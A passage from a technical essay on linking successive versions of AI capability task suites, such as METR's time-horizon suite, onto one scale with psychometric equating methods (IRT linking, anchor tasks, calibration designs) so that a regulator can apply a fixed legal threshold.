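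Holland considers it easy to check whether the link between two tests is the same for every group of test-takers. The regulator estimates the link separately for each group and compares the results, and Dorans and Holland proposed measures of how far they differ. The check is harder for AI because there are few test-takers. Dividing METR's 26 models by developer would leave only a handful in each group, so the check would reveal only large differences.

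### Lord's theorem

The equity requirement, read strictly, is nearly impossible to meet. In 1980, the psychometrician Frederic Lord argued that two tests can satisfy it only if both are free of measurement error or if they are strictly parallel, question by question. No real test is free of error, and scores on strictly parallel tests need no conversion because a given score already means the same on both.

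Suppose, as an extreme case, that the old version has only 8-hour tasks and the new one only 40-hour tasks, and that every agent passes all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails all longer ones. An agent with a 4-hour horizon scores zero on both versions. An agent with a 20-hour horizon gets full marks on the old version and zero on the new one. Both agents score zero on the new version but differ on the old one, so no rule could convert their new scores into their old ones.

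Van der Linden (*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, 2019) found a mistaken statistical assumption in Lord's proof but showed that the theorem still holds because test scores come in discrete steps. Van der Linden also showed that relaxing the problem reverses the result, so that any two tests of the same ability can be equated, even if they differ in length and reliability. The approach that Moses attributes to van der Linden uses a different conversion at each level of ability. In the example, a zero on the new version would convert to zero for the weaker agent and to full marks for the stronger one.

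This would be hard to use in law. The regulator would need to know a model's ability before converting its score, but the test is meant to measure that ability. Two models with identical records on the official suite could also receive different official results. Moses adds that such conversions probably violate other requirements on the list, including population invariance.

Testing programmes still equate scores despite Lord's theorem. They build forms to tight specifications to keep violations of the requirements small, and accept an approximate conversion. Programmes that only decide who passes, such as licensing exams, focus their checks on the pass mark, monitoring how many people pass and how large the measurement error is near that mark. A regulator with a single legal threshold at 40 hours could do the same, and tolerate a poor link at 2 hours if the link at 40 hours was good.

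Item response theory can also remove the need to convert total scores. If the regulator can place the tasks from both versions on one scale of difficulty, it can estimate a model's ability from whichever tasks the model took. In the extreme example, the regulator would not have to convert a zero on the new version's 40-hour tasks. It would conclude from that score only that the agent's horizon is below 40 hours.

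### Longer tasks and higher school grades

To follow a child's progress in mathematics, schools have long had to put scores from different grades' tests on one scale. Holland calls this vertical scaling. The tests measure similar abilities with similar reliability, but they deliberately differ in difficulty and are taken by different groups of students. Tests for neighbouring grades typically share some questions, which psychometricians use to link each pair of tests and form a chain across grades.

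When a task suite gets harder as AI improves, each new version is like the test for a higher school grade, and the newest models are like the older pupils. Version 5 might share no tasks with version 1, so any comparison between them would depend on every link between consecutive versions.

A vertical scale puts scores from tests for different grades on one scale, but it does not make them interchangeable. *South Carolina Standard Setting Study 2*, a literature review, explains that these tests cannot be equated because their content changes from grade to grade. Even the link between neighbouring grades can depend on which students supply the data. Holland expects a link between fourth-grade and fifth-grade reading tests to differ somewhat depending on whether fourth graders or fifth graders take them.

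The results also depend on the method used to build the scale, so much that psychometricians have called a vertical scale a "folding ruler". Moses recounts that on several scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in the higher grades, so weak students appeared to be catching up with strong ones. Scales built by other methods showed a different pattern of growth. Nobody established the cause for certain, but researchers suspected early estimation methods and tests that measured more than one ability. Later scales have mostly avoided the problem, but choices such as the item response model still affect the spread of scores.

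The choice of shared questions also matters. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) used the Rasch model to link mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 through different sets of shared questions. Estimated growth between grades was much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade than from the lower one, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade questions also seemed more prone to comparability problems.

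If AI tasks behaved similarly, linking two versions through long shared tasks rather than short ones would make newer models' lead over older models look larger. The regulator would then attribute more of the newer models' success on the new version to ability and less to easier tasks, and would give them longer official horizons.

Other evidence suggests that comparability depends heavily on whether the statistical model fits the data. In the simulations of *Anchors aweigh*, Rasch scales underestimated growth when true growth was large and weak students could guess the answers to hard questions. The choice of shared questions also affected the results under those conditions. Without guessing, the estimates were unbiased. Agents can't pass a 40-hour programming task by guessing, but a loophole in the scoring program would have a similar effect, because weak agents would pass hard tasks. *Effects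 of vertical scaling methods on linear growth estimation* is more encouraging. It found that even without large samples, vertical scales did not grossly distort growth as long as a test had at least 20 questions, although it used an item response model that suited the data.

None of these studies gives a margin of error for AI, but even a modest disagreement between methods would matter. At the slope used in the earlier examples, a difference of half a logit would change a time horizon from 40 hours to 71. A regulator should therefore set the linking method by rule before it sees which models the method would put over the threshold. This would stop anyone from choosing a method for its result, though it would not ensure that the method is right.

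### Who takes which test

Testing programmes use three main designs to tell a difference between test-takers from a difference between tests.

In the simplest design, the same people take both tests, so any systematic difference comes from the tests. Moses notes that this works with relatively small samples, but only if the first test does not affect the second. It can, because people get tired and learn from the first test. Programmes can measure such effects by having half the group take the tests in reverse order, but they can seldom ask people to sit two full exams.

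A second design is to give each person one of the two tests, chosen at random. With thousands of students, the two groups are almost equally able, but there are too few AI models for this to work. Suppose a regulator randomly split 26 models, whose horizons had a standard deviation of two doublings, into two groups of 13. One group's average horizon would typically be about 1.7 times the other's by chance, and the regulator would mistake that gap for a difference between the suites.

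Programmes that cannot arrange either design give different groups different tests with some questions in common. The shared questions show how far the groups differ in ability. Suppose older models pass 40% of the shared tasks and newer models pass 60%, a gap of about 0.8 logits. On the remaining tasks, the older models pass 40% of the old ones and the newer models pass 70% of the new ones, a gap of about 1.25 logits. The newer models' greater ability accounts for 0.8 logits of that gap, so the new tasks must be roughly 0.4 logits easier. This assumes that the newer models would have had the same lead on the remaining tasks as on the shared ones, which nobody has observed because neither group took the other's remaining tasks.

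With AI, a regulator can often use the simplest design, which is to run the same reference models on both versions of the suite. If the models are frozen, meaning their weights no longer change, and every run starts afresh, then neither fatigue nor memory carries over from one version to the other. The regulator can therefore run the versions in any order and as many times as its budget allows.

Researchers already link AI tests this way. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. To save computation, they divided the questions into batches of at least 100 and estimated the difficulties in each batch separately, which left every batch with its own scale. They could then align the scales because the same models had answered every question. A regulator would use the same design, but with far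 fewer models and much longer tasks, so its link would be less precise.

The design requires access to the old models. If a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it on next year's suite unless the law requires the developer to keep a working copy or the regulator already holds one.

The software that turns a model into an agent also changes over time. If the regulator takes an old model's stored result on version 1 and runs the model on version 2 with better software, the model's time horizon may rise by ten hours because of the software, and the new suite will look easier than it is. Keeping the old software avoids this, but it may lack tools that the new tasks require. The safest course is to rerun both versions with the same software, which requires keeping the old tasks working after they are retired.

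Old models may also be too weak to show how hard the new tasks are. At the same slope as before, a model with a 5-hour horizon should pass 14% of 40-hour tasks but only 5% of 160-hour tasks. If it fails every long task, the regulator learns that those tasks are hard for the model but not how hard. Li and colleagues excluded the very weakest models because they passed almost no tasks, which made the estimates unstable. Very strong models pass everything on the old version, so their results don't show how hard those tasks are either. Only models that pass some tasks and fail others on both versions are much use for linking the two, and there may be few of them after a large jump in task length.

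### Does the scale need equal intervals?

A more basic objection is that AI capability cannot be measured on a scale with equal intervals. A 10-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nothing guarantees that equal steps in time horizon are equal steps in capability. For example, the time horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. That single upgrade was a bigger advance in hours than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, yet it was only a little over one doubling among many. Using logits does not solve this problem, because equal steps in the log-odds of passing a task need not be equal steps in capability.

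The same dispute dates back to the start of mental testing. Moses quotes Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who introduced their intelligence test in 1905. They conceded that it only ranked people, but added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure".

For a single legal threshold, a ranking may be enough, as long as the threshold's location is stable. A model at 35 hours is below a 40-hour threshold and a model at 45 hours is above it, whether the regulator reports results in hours, doublings or logits. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another changes the distances between models but not which of them are over the threshold.

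That reply is sound if the regulator can locate the line directly on the new version. Suppose the old version put one reference model at 38 hours and another at 42. The regulator could run both on the new version and set the new line between their results, without assuming anything about intervals. If the nearest reference models were at 20 and 70 hours, the ranking alone would allow a wide range of lines, and the regulator would need the spacing of the scale to choose one.

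Intervals matter even more when the evidence for the link comes from far below the line. If the new suite appears 0.3 logits easier on shared tasks of 1 to 4 hours, applying that correction at 40 hours assumes the difference is the same there. The objection is therefore a reason to concentrate shared tasks and reference models around the line. It has more force against a law with several tiers or claims about how fast AI is improving, because both depend on distances along the whole scale.

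### When models differ in more than one ability

Even a ranking is unstable if the tasks draw on several abilities. Suppose success depends on coding skill and on judgment, and two models have these abilities, in logits:

| | Coding | Judgment | Old version (80% coding) | New version (40% coding) | New version after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

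The last column corrects for average difficulty by adding 0.3 to both results on the new version, which makes the two models' average the same as on the old version. If the legal threshold is 1.2 logits, model A is above it and model B below it on the old version. On the new version, B is above it and A below it even after the correction, although neither model has changed. No other correction that treats both models alike would help, because B would still be ahead of A.

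Longer tasks are the most serious threat to the requirement that both tests measure the same construct, because they may well need a different mix of abilities, and open-ended tasks like those METR has begun to use almost certainly do. The legal effects would also be uneven. A revision could bring one developer's models under a safety review and release another's from it, and both developers could fairly say that only the test had changed.

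Better statistics cannot fully correct for a change in the mix of work between versions, but a specification can limit the change. Before the first version comes into force, the regulator could fix what share of the tasks at each length comes from each kind of work, and keep those shares at every revision. It could also publish separate results for each kind, so that a shift in the mix would be visible. The drawback is that the suite would keep testing the kinds of work its drafters thought important, even if the dangerous uses of AI turned out to lie elsewhere. Changing the shares would then be a decision about what the law covers, and the regulator should make it openly, not as routine maintenance of the test.

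## How are two versions put on one scale, step by step?

Suppose the regulator keeps the same mix of work in both versions of its suite and carries five tasks over unchanged from version 1 to version 2. Psychometricians call such shared tasks anchors. One group of AI models attempts version 1, and a newer group attempts version 2 a year later. The regulator fits an item response model to each set of results, which gives it two lists of task difficulties and AI model abilities. The five anchors are on both lists, but with different difficulty estimates.

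### Why the two lists disagree

In the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any gap or prediction. The passes and failures therefore don't determine where zero lies, so the fitting software has to choose. A common choice is the average ability of the AI models tested. If the second group of models is stronger, zero on the second list stands for a higher ability than zero on the first, and every anchor task gets a lower difficulty number on the second list.

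The size of the unit can differ too. Many analyses use the two-parameter model, which gives each task its own slope, a:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty gives the same predictions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had to remove this ambiguity before comparing one fit with another. Software often removes it by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. If the newer AI models are closer together in ability than the older ones were, one unit on the second list is then a smaller difference in ability than one unit on the first.

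If the item response model holds and the anchor tasks are still as hard as they were, the lists can differ in no other way, apart from estimation error. One stretch, A, and one shift, B, then convert every ability:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

The regulator converts difficulties with the same formula and divides the slopes by A, which leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. If all tasks have the same fixed slope, as in the Rasch model, both lists are already in logits, so A is 1 and only the shift is unknown.

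A scale set by a suite's shortest and longest tasks works within one version but can change between versions. Nguyen and Fithian set their scale by fixing the conversion curve, which turns human time into difficulty for AI, at the shortest and longest tasks in METR's suite. If METR added an 80-hour task and repeated the analysis, the upper fixed point would move from 30 hours to 80. Abilities from the two analyses would then be on different scales, even for an AI model with identical results.

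### Five anchor tasks

The table gives invented difficulties for the five anchor tasks, in logits.

| Human time of anchor task | Difficulty on version 1 | Difficulty on version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −1.0 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 hours | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 hours | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The distances between the tasks are the same in both columns, so A is 1. The difficulties average 0.5 on version 1 and −0.7 on version 2, so B is 1.2. If each fit puts zero at the average ability of its own AI models, B also means that the newer group is, on average, 1.2 logits more able than the older one.

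A new AI model with an ability of 1.0 on version 2's scale has an ability of 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 on version 1's scale. The regulator converts this to hours with version 1's conversion curve. In this example, difficulty is 0 at one hour and rises by 0.5 logits with each doubling of human time. An ability of 2.2 is therefore 4.4 doublings above one hour, and the time horizon is 2^4.4, or about 21 hours.

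If the legal threshold were 24 hours, which corresponds to 2.29 logits, this AI model would be only 0.09 logits below it. Without the link, the regulator might have read the ability of 1.0 directly from version 1's curve and reported a horizon of 4 hours.

The link also places version 2's new tasks on the old scale, so we can answer the question that the 35-hour and 45-hour results left open at the start. Suppose the new 8-hour tasks have an average difficulty of −0.2 on version 2's scale. That converts to 1.0 on version 1's scale, where the curve gives 1.5 for 8-hour tasks. The new tasks are therefore half a logit easier for AI than old tasks of the same length. METR's method would have treated them as equally hard and attributed the difference to the AI models' ability.

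New tasks can also extend the curve. The longest anchor takes 16 hours, so the 21-hour result assumes that the line stays straight beyond that point. If new 40-hour tasks have an average difficulty of 1.5 on version 2's scale, their average on version 1's scale is 2.7. A straight line predicts 2.66, so these tasks would support the assumption.

### When the anchor tasks disagree

In practice, the five differences would not be identical, because every difficulty is an estimate. Suppose the 16-hour task comes out at 1.3 on version 2 instead of 0.8 because a few AI models failed it by chance. Its difference is then 0.7, while the others are still 1.2.

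The simplest remedy is mean/mean linking. For Rasch tests, the regulator gets B by subtracting the anchors' average difficulty on the new version from their average on the old one. The new average is now −0.6, so B falls to 1.1, and the AI model in the example gets 18 hours instead of 21. In the two-parameter model, the method also needs a stretch, A, which is the anchors' average slope on the new version divided by their average slope on the old one.

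Mean/sigma linking gets the stretch from the spread of the difficulties instead. A is the standard deviation of the old difficulties divided by that of the new ones, and B is the old mean minus A times the new mean. The bad luck on one task has widened the new spread, so A comes out at 0.86 and B at 1.02. The AI model's ability becomes 1.88 and its horizon about 14 hours. An error in one difficulty has changed A, which should reflect only a difference in units. The method is especially sensitive to errors in the easiest and hardest anchors, because those tasks contribute most to the spread. AI models mostly pass or mostly fail these tasks, so their difficulties are also the least certain.

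Mean/sigma does better when the units differ. Suppose the software set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1 in both fits, and the newer AI models were half as spread out as the older ones. The five anchors would then have new difficulties of −4.4, −2.4, −1.4, −0.4 and 1.6, twice as far apart as before. Mean/sigma correctly gives an A of 0.5 and a B of 1.2. Subtracting the averages without rescaling would give a shift of 1.9, which is right only for tasks of average difficulty.

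Two further methods compare the chances of success that the difficulties imply. Haebara linking draws, for each anchor task, the curve of success against ability from each version's estimates, and chooses A and B to bring the two curves together. In symbols, it minimises

Σᵢ ∫ [Pᵢ,old(θ) − Pᵢ,new(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

where Pᵢ,new is task i's curve after conversion to the old scale, and the weight w(θ) is largest at the abilities that matter most. Stocking-Lord linking adds up the curves first, so it matches the total number of anchor tasks that an AI model of each ability should pass:

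∫ [Σᵢ Pᵢ,old(θ) − Σᵢ Pᵢ,new(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

Using curves helps because an error counts only as much as it changes the predictions. For an AI model with an ability of 0, raising a task's difficulty from 0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of success from 50% to 38%. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 cuts the chance only from 1.8% to 1.1%, so a poor estimate for a very hard task has little effect. In the example with the unlucky 16-hour task, Haebara linking with A held at 1 and weights centred on zero gives roughly 20 hours, closer to the correct 21 than either simpler method.

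Stocking-Lord lets errors cancel. If one anchor seems half a logit too hard and a similar one half a logit too easy, the total expected score barely changes, so the method corrects little. Haebara penalises both discrepancies. Neither method is clearly better, but a regulator would probably want to see the task-by-task differences with either one, because two anchors that have shifted in opposite directions need investigating.

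The standard version of Haebara linking is asymmetric, which is a drawback for legal use. If some anchors have changed in difficulty, linking old to new can give a different result from linking new to old (Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026, *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*). This breaks the symmetry requirement for equating, though symmetric versions of the method exist.

These methods usually square the differences, which gives one large outlier a lot of influence. Robust linking limits that influence by measuring disagreement differently, and it can be used with any of these methods. Its simplest form replaces the mean with the median. With four differences of 1.2 and one of 0.7, the mean is 1.1 but the median is 1.2, so the median gives the right shift despite the unlucky task. The same would happen if the odd difference came from a leaked task, provided that most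 of the anchors were sound.

### One fit for both versions, or fixed difficulties

The regulator can use concurrent calibration, which fits all the results together, instead of making two lists and reconciling them. Each anchor task has one difficulty, each group of AI models has its own average ability, and tasks that a group never attempted count as missing data, as the tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* explains. All the estimates are then on one scale, so the regulator doesn't need to calculate A or B. The anchor difficulties should also be more precise, because both groups' results contribute to them.

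In fixed calibration, the regulator fixes the anchor difficulties at their version 1 values and estimates everything else on version 2. In the example, it would hold the five anchors at −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and estimate the newer group's average ability at about 1.2.

Both approaches assume that every anchor task is exactly as hard as before. If an anchor has become easier, the change appears as greater ability in the AI models. Engels and colleagues simulated tests taken at two points in time, with some shared questions changing in difficulty. When the changes did not cancel out, concurrent and fixed calibration were the least accurate of five approaches at recovering the true growth in ability. Regularised estimation was the most accurate. It allows each anchor's difficulty to change but penalises such changes, so that small ones shrink to zero and only large ones remain. Robust linking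 came second.

The simulations favour these methods somewhat, since Engels and colleagues let only a minority of the shared questions change. Every method needs some assumption of this kind, because if every anchor became 0.5 logits easier, the results would look exactly as if the AI models had become 0.5 logits more able.

Earlier studies found that concurrent calibration works well when the statistical model is right and the anchors have not changed, but it can still fail to reach a solution. In *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021) simulated four successive reading tests of 25 questions each, modelled on a German study that follows people's skills over their lives. Neighbouring tests shared between 3 and 9 questions, and either 500 or 3,000 simulated people took them. Concurrent calibration reached a solution in only 50.8% of 1,600 samples. Fixed calibration,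 mean/mean linking and a version of mean/mean that gives more weight to precisely estimated questions always reached one and performed almost identically.

Part of the joint fit's failure may be due to the software, because Fischer and colleagues used a different numerical procedure for it to save computing time. But a regulator with a small suite should still take the result seriously. The study also suggests that the choice between the simpler methods matters little as long as the anchors' difficulty doesn't change. When the questions differed moderately in slope, which violates the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes, the separate methods recovered average ability less well, though still satisfactorily overall.

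Concurrent calibration has another disadvantage in law. Each time the regulator adds results, the joint fit re-estimates everything, including the abilities of AI models tested years ago. An AI model with a 23-hour horizon under version 1 might have a 25-hour horizon after version 2's results are added, which would put it over a 24-hour threshold without anyone retesting it. Fixed calibration and separate fits don't change the old results.

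A joint fit also needs to be converted to the scale the law already uses. Medical researchers had this problem when they added new questionnaires for cancer patients to an established health scale. In *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients*, they fitted all the questions together and then used the Stocking-Lord method to convert the result to the established scale. A regulator would treat version 1's scale as the established one and would have to convert every later fit back to it.

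### Epoch's Capabilities Index

AI researchers already fit many tests together in this way. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models and benchmarks on a single scale. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their data covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. They modelled each score as

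score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with an average score in place of a single pass or fail.

AI models tested on several benchmarks serve as anchors here. If one model scores 90% on benchmark X and 30% on benchmark Y, Y is harder, and the result of a second model tested only on Y can then be compared with results on X. The method fails without enough overlap, so Ho and colleagues left out AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

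They fixed the shift and the stretch by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. If a new fit put these two models at 2 and 4 on its raw scale, Epoch would multiply every capability by 10 and add 110. This scale is easier to interpret because most readers have a better idea of what GPT-5 can do than of how hard WinoGrande is.

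Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. The two pinned models have no uncertainty only because Epoch fixes their positions by definition. Uncertainty about how far apart they really are makes the other models' scores uncertain too, and the effect is larger for models further from the pins. If the true distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% larger than the fit suggested, a model reported at 170 should have been at about 168, while models between the two pins would hardly move.

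Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so an AI model's score can change when another developer's model is tested on a new benchmark. This suits researchers who want the best current estimate. A legal scale would need the published difficulties to stay fixed between revisions, because otherwise developers could not predict whether their models would fall above or below a threshold.

A regulator needs some caution before freezing the difficulties of new tasks. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few AI models do well on them and the scores bunch near zero, where very hard and extremely hard benchmarks give almost the same results. If a regulator fixed the difficulty of its longest tasks while scores were still near zero, the first AI models to pass them would be rated as more capable than they are. Epoch tries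 to limit such problems by including an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

The index does not measure hours, but Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts their capability estimates into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted the exponential formula on about 60% of the AI models for which METR had horizons and kept the rest for validation, with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, it gives a horizon of about three hours, against METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%. The ten best AI models in the paper were within about 0.2 of one another, which is a factor of two in hours. The formula is accurate enough for following a trend, but too rough for deciding whether an AI model has reached a legal threshold.

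### Predicting human time from AI results

Version 2's new tasks also need human completion times, but timing people on 40-hour tasks is slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes estimating how hard each task is for AI and inferring from that how long it would take a person.

BRIDGE first fitted a two-parameter model to passes and failures from METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks together. It then used METR's tasks, which had known human times, to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. BRIDGE uses this line to estimate the human time for tasks that nobody has timed.

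BRIDGE predicted task times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests with recorded times for the first human solution. Its predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks. They were much more accurate than the estimates Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions, which were consistently too high. BRIDGE also beat a simpler method based on the share of AI models that passed each task. That method ignores how able the models were, and its estimates were far too low.

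The 92.3% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because it allows for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, so a task predicted to take 24 hours could take anywhere from 12 to 48. On Cybench, the R² was only 0.45, which left more than half of the variation in human times unexplained. Liu and colleagues also excluded tasks that no AI model had solved, because they couldn't estimate a task's difficulty from failures alone. A regulator adds long tasks because current AI models fail most of them, so BRIDGE would often be unusable for the long tasks the regulator most needed it for.

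The straight line is also doubtful on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A task with a difficulty in that range could take a person 3 minutes or 25, and AI results would barely help to tell which. If the curve had a similar flat stretch around 24 hours, the same problem would arise for BRIDGE at the legal line.

A deeper problem for a regulator is that the method is circular. Suppose a new task takes people 40 hours, but AI models find it no harder than an old 10-hour task. BRIDGE would label it 10 hours. Every new task would fall on the old line, because BRIDGE uses that line to assign its hours. The regulator could then never discover that the relation between human time and difficulty had changed, and would have no evidence that AI models could do work that takes people a week.

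The 10-hour label has the advantage of keeping the legal line at the same level of ability, because an AI model that passes the task half the time has the ability that corresponded to a 10-hour horizon on the old scale. But the hours then no longer describe human work and are just another name for logits. If the legislature chose hours because it cared about how much human work AI could do, the label would not serve that purpose.

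A reasonable compromise is to time people on some of the new tasks at each length and predict the times for the rest. If BRIDGE predicted 10 hours for each of ten tasks and people took 40, the regulator would know that the old line no longer fit. Without such a sample, no amount of AI testing would reveal the error.

BRIDGE and Epoch's index also ranked the top AI models differently. Epoch's index put Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the two projects used different benchmarks. If so, no correction for average difficulty can fix the disagreement.

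### A few dozen examinees

The methods for calculating A and B were developed alongside large testing programmes. *Obtaining a common scale for item response theory item parameters*, by Hanson and Béguin, is a well-known comparison of separate and joint fitting. It simulated 1,000 or 3,000 people taking each version of a 60-question test, whereas Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI models.

When N independent test-takers of known ability each attempt a task once, the standard error of its difficulty under the Rasch model is at least 2/√N logits. It reaches that minimum only if every test-taker has an even chance of passing. The minimum is 0.04 logits with 3,000 test-takers and 0.39 with 26. If a different group of 26 AI models attempts each version and the regulator averages over the five anchors, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the shift B at about 0.25 logits at best, or half a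 doubling. For the AI model in the example, one standard error either way gives a range of 15 to 30 hours, which includes the 24-hour line. With 3,000 test-takers per version, the range would be 20.4 to 21.8 hours.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, confirmed in simulations that the uncertainty in estimated difficulties and slopes falls with the square root of the number of AI models. To halve it, the regulator would have to test about 104 AI models instead of 26, but there may not be 104 that can do long tasks.

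Running the same AI models more often helps much less, because repeated runs on a task tend to end the same way. If the correlation between results is ρ, n of them carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, six runs would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs. Takayama and Shimizu note that even independent runs would only measure one AI model more precisely, and would not show how others would do.

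Different AI models are not fully independent either, because developers build new ones from old ones and train them on overlapping data. Takayama and Shimizu analysed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, for 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards. On questions about government and politics, many models derived from those of the company Mistral formed a separate group. Their estimated abilities were higher than those of other models with similar average scores, apparently because they did better on the questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Thousands of entries may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent models.

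Suppose any two AI models' results on a task have a correlation of 0.2 after accounting for ability. By the same formula, 26 models then provide about as much information as four independent ones, and 100 provide less than five would. An anchor task can look easier on version 2 simply because more models from a family with a shared strength took that version.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically, comparing four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable estimates of task difficulty and unreliable rankings when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities were skewed or clustered. A regulator's suite would be small enough for the classical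 methods, but it would cover few AI models, and their abilities would be clustered because the leading developers release similar models at about the same time.

Liu and colleagues report a more encouraging test of missing data. After they deleted 70% of BRIDGE's observed results at random, the re-estimated difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals, and the abilities 0.98. But rank correlation doesn't detect a shift in the whole scale. If every difficulty had moved up by a full logit, the correlation would have been perfect, and every horizon read off the old curve would have been wrong. The test shows that sparse results can still put tasks in the right order, but a legal threshold also requires the right difficulty levels.

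With so few examinees, the regulator should estimate as few parameters as possible, which means avoiding a separate slope for each task and a stretch between versions. If it uses one slope for all tasks in both versions, the stretch A is 1 by construction, and the mean or median of the anchor differences gives B. This introduces some bias if tasks differ in slope. Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is tolerable when the differences are moderate, although their simulations used at least 500 test-takers.

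More informative results would also improve the difficulty estimates. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 AI models scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer helped slightly more than adding 100 scored only as pass or fail. This method needs a list of possible answers, which a 20-hour programming task doesn't have. The nearest equivalent would be to score intermediate steps, which the regulator would have to write into the task from the start.

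The shortage of AI models affects difficulties more than abilities, because each difficulty is estimated from a few dozen models, while each ability is estimated from the tasks that model attempts, and a suite can have hundreds. Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty of abilities falls with the square root of the number of tasks. This is a reason to link versions through reference models as well as anchor tasks. The formulas are the same, with abilities in place of difficulties. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* applies mean/sigma linking to shared examinees in this way.

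The regulator can also check the two kinds of link against each other. Suppose the reference models average 1.5 logits on version 1 and 0.4 on version 2. That is a shift of 1.1, compared with 1.2 from the five anchor tasks. The AI model in the example then has a horizon of 18 hours by one link and 21 by the other. Both are below 24 hours, so the difference doesn't affect the legal result. If the links had given 22 and 26 hours, the regulator would have to find out which tasks or reference models caused the difference before it could say whether the law applied.

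## Which tasks and which AI models should be carried over?

A regulator can reduce the risk of two conflicting links by choosing its anchor tasks and reference models well. This choice probably deserves more attention than the linking formula. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams and found that they were often about equally accurate. Rasch methods were among the best when 100 people or fewer took each version, so they suit a regulator with a few dozen AI models.

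### How many anchor tasks?

The usual minimum number of shared questions, or anchors, is 20 or a fifth of the test, whichever is larger. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, give the fifth as a rule of thumb, while the tutorial *Equating Tests. Part 2* recommends more than 30 anchors, based on experience. Few experiments have tested this. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, describe a 1988 comparison in which sets of 10 to 30 anchors worked well alongside 45 other questions, but a set of five did not. In another comparison, 12, 20 and 30 anchors in a 60-question test gave similar results.

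Small sets of anchors give unreliable estimates of the shift between two versions because even sound anchors imply different shifts. In the tutorial's worked example, two tests share 28 questions, and the shifts implied by individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.39 logits. The standard error of the average shift is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of anchors, so it would be 0.17 logits with five anchors and 0.09 with 20. If difficulty rises by 0.5 logits with each doubling of human time, as in the last section's example, those are errors of about 27% and 13% in hours.

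Testing programmes often leave out the error from the choice of anchors and report a standard error that covers only the chance involved in who took the test. Michaelides and Haertel (2004), in *Sampling of Common Items*, calculated the error from anchor choice in a US state's assessment and found that it was about as large as the error from who took the test. Only adding anchors reduces it; testing more people does not, and neither would testing more AI models.

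For a suite the size of METR's version 1.1, a fifth would be 46 tasks. METR appears to have kept many more than that when it revised its original suite. This is harder for a regulator with a smaller suite of long tasks. If it can include only 30 tasks, keeping 20 as anchors leaves room for just 10 new ones, so most of the suite would stay the same. Weber and colleagues point out the same problem for short psychological tests with questions that take a long time to answer.

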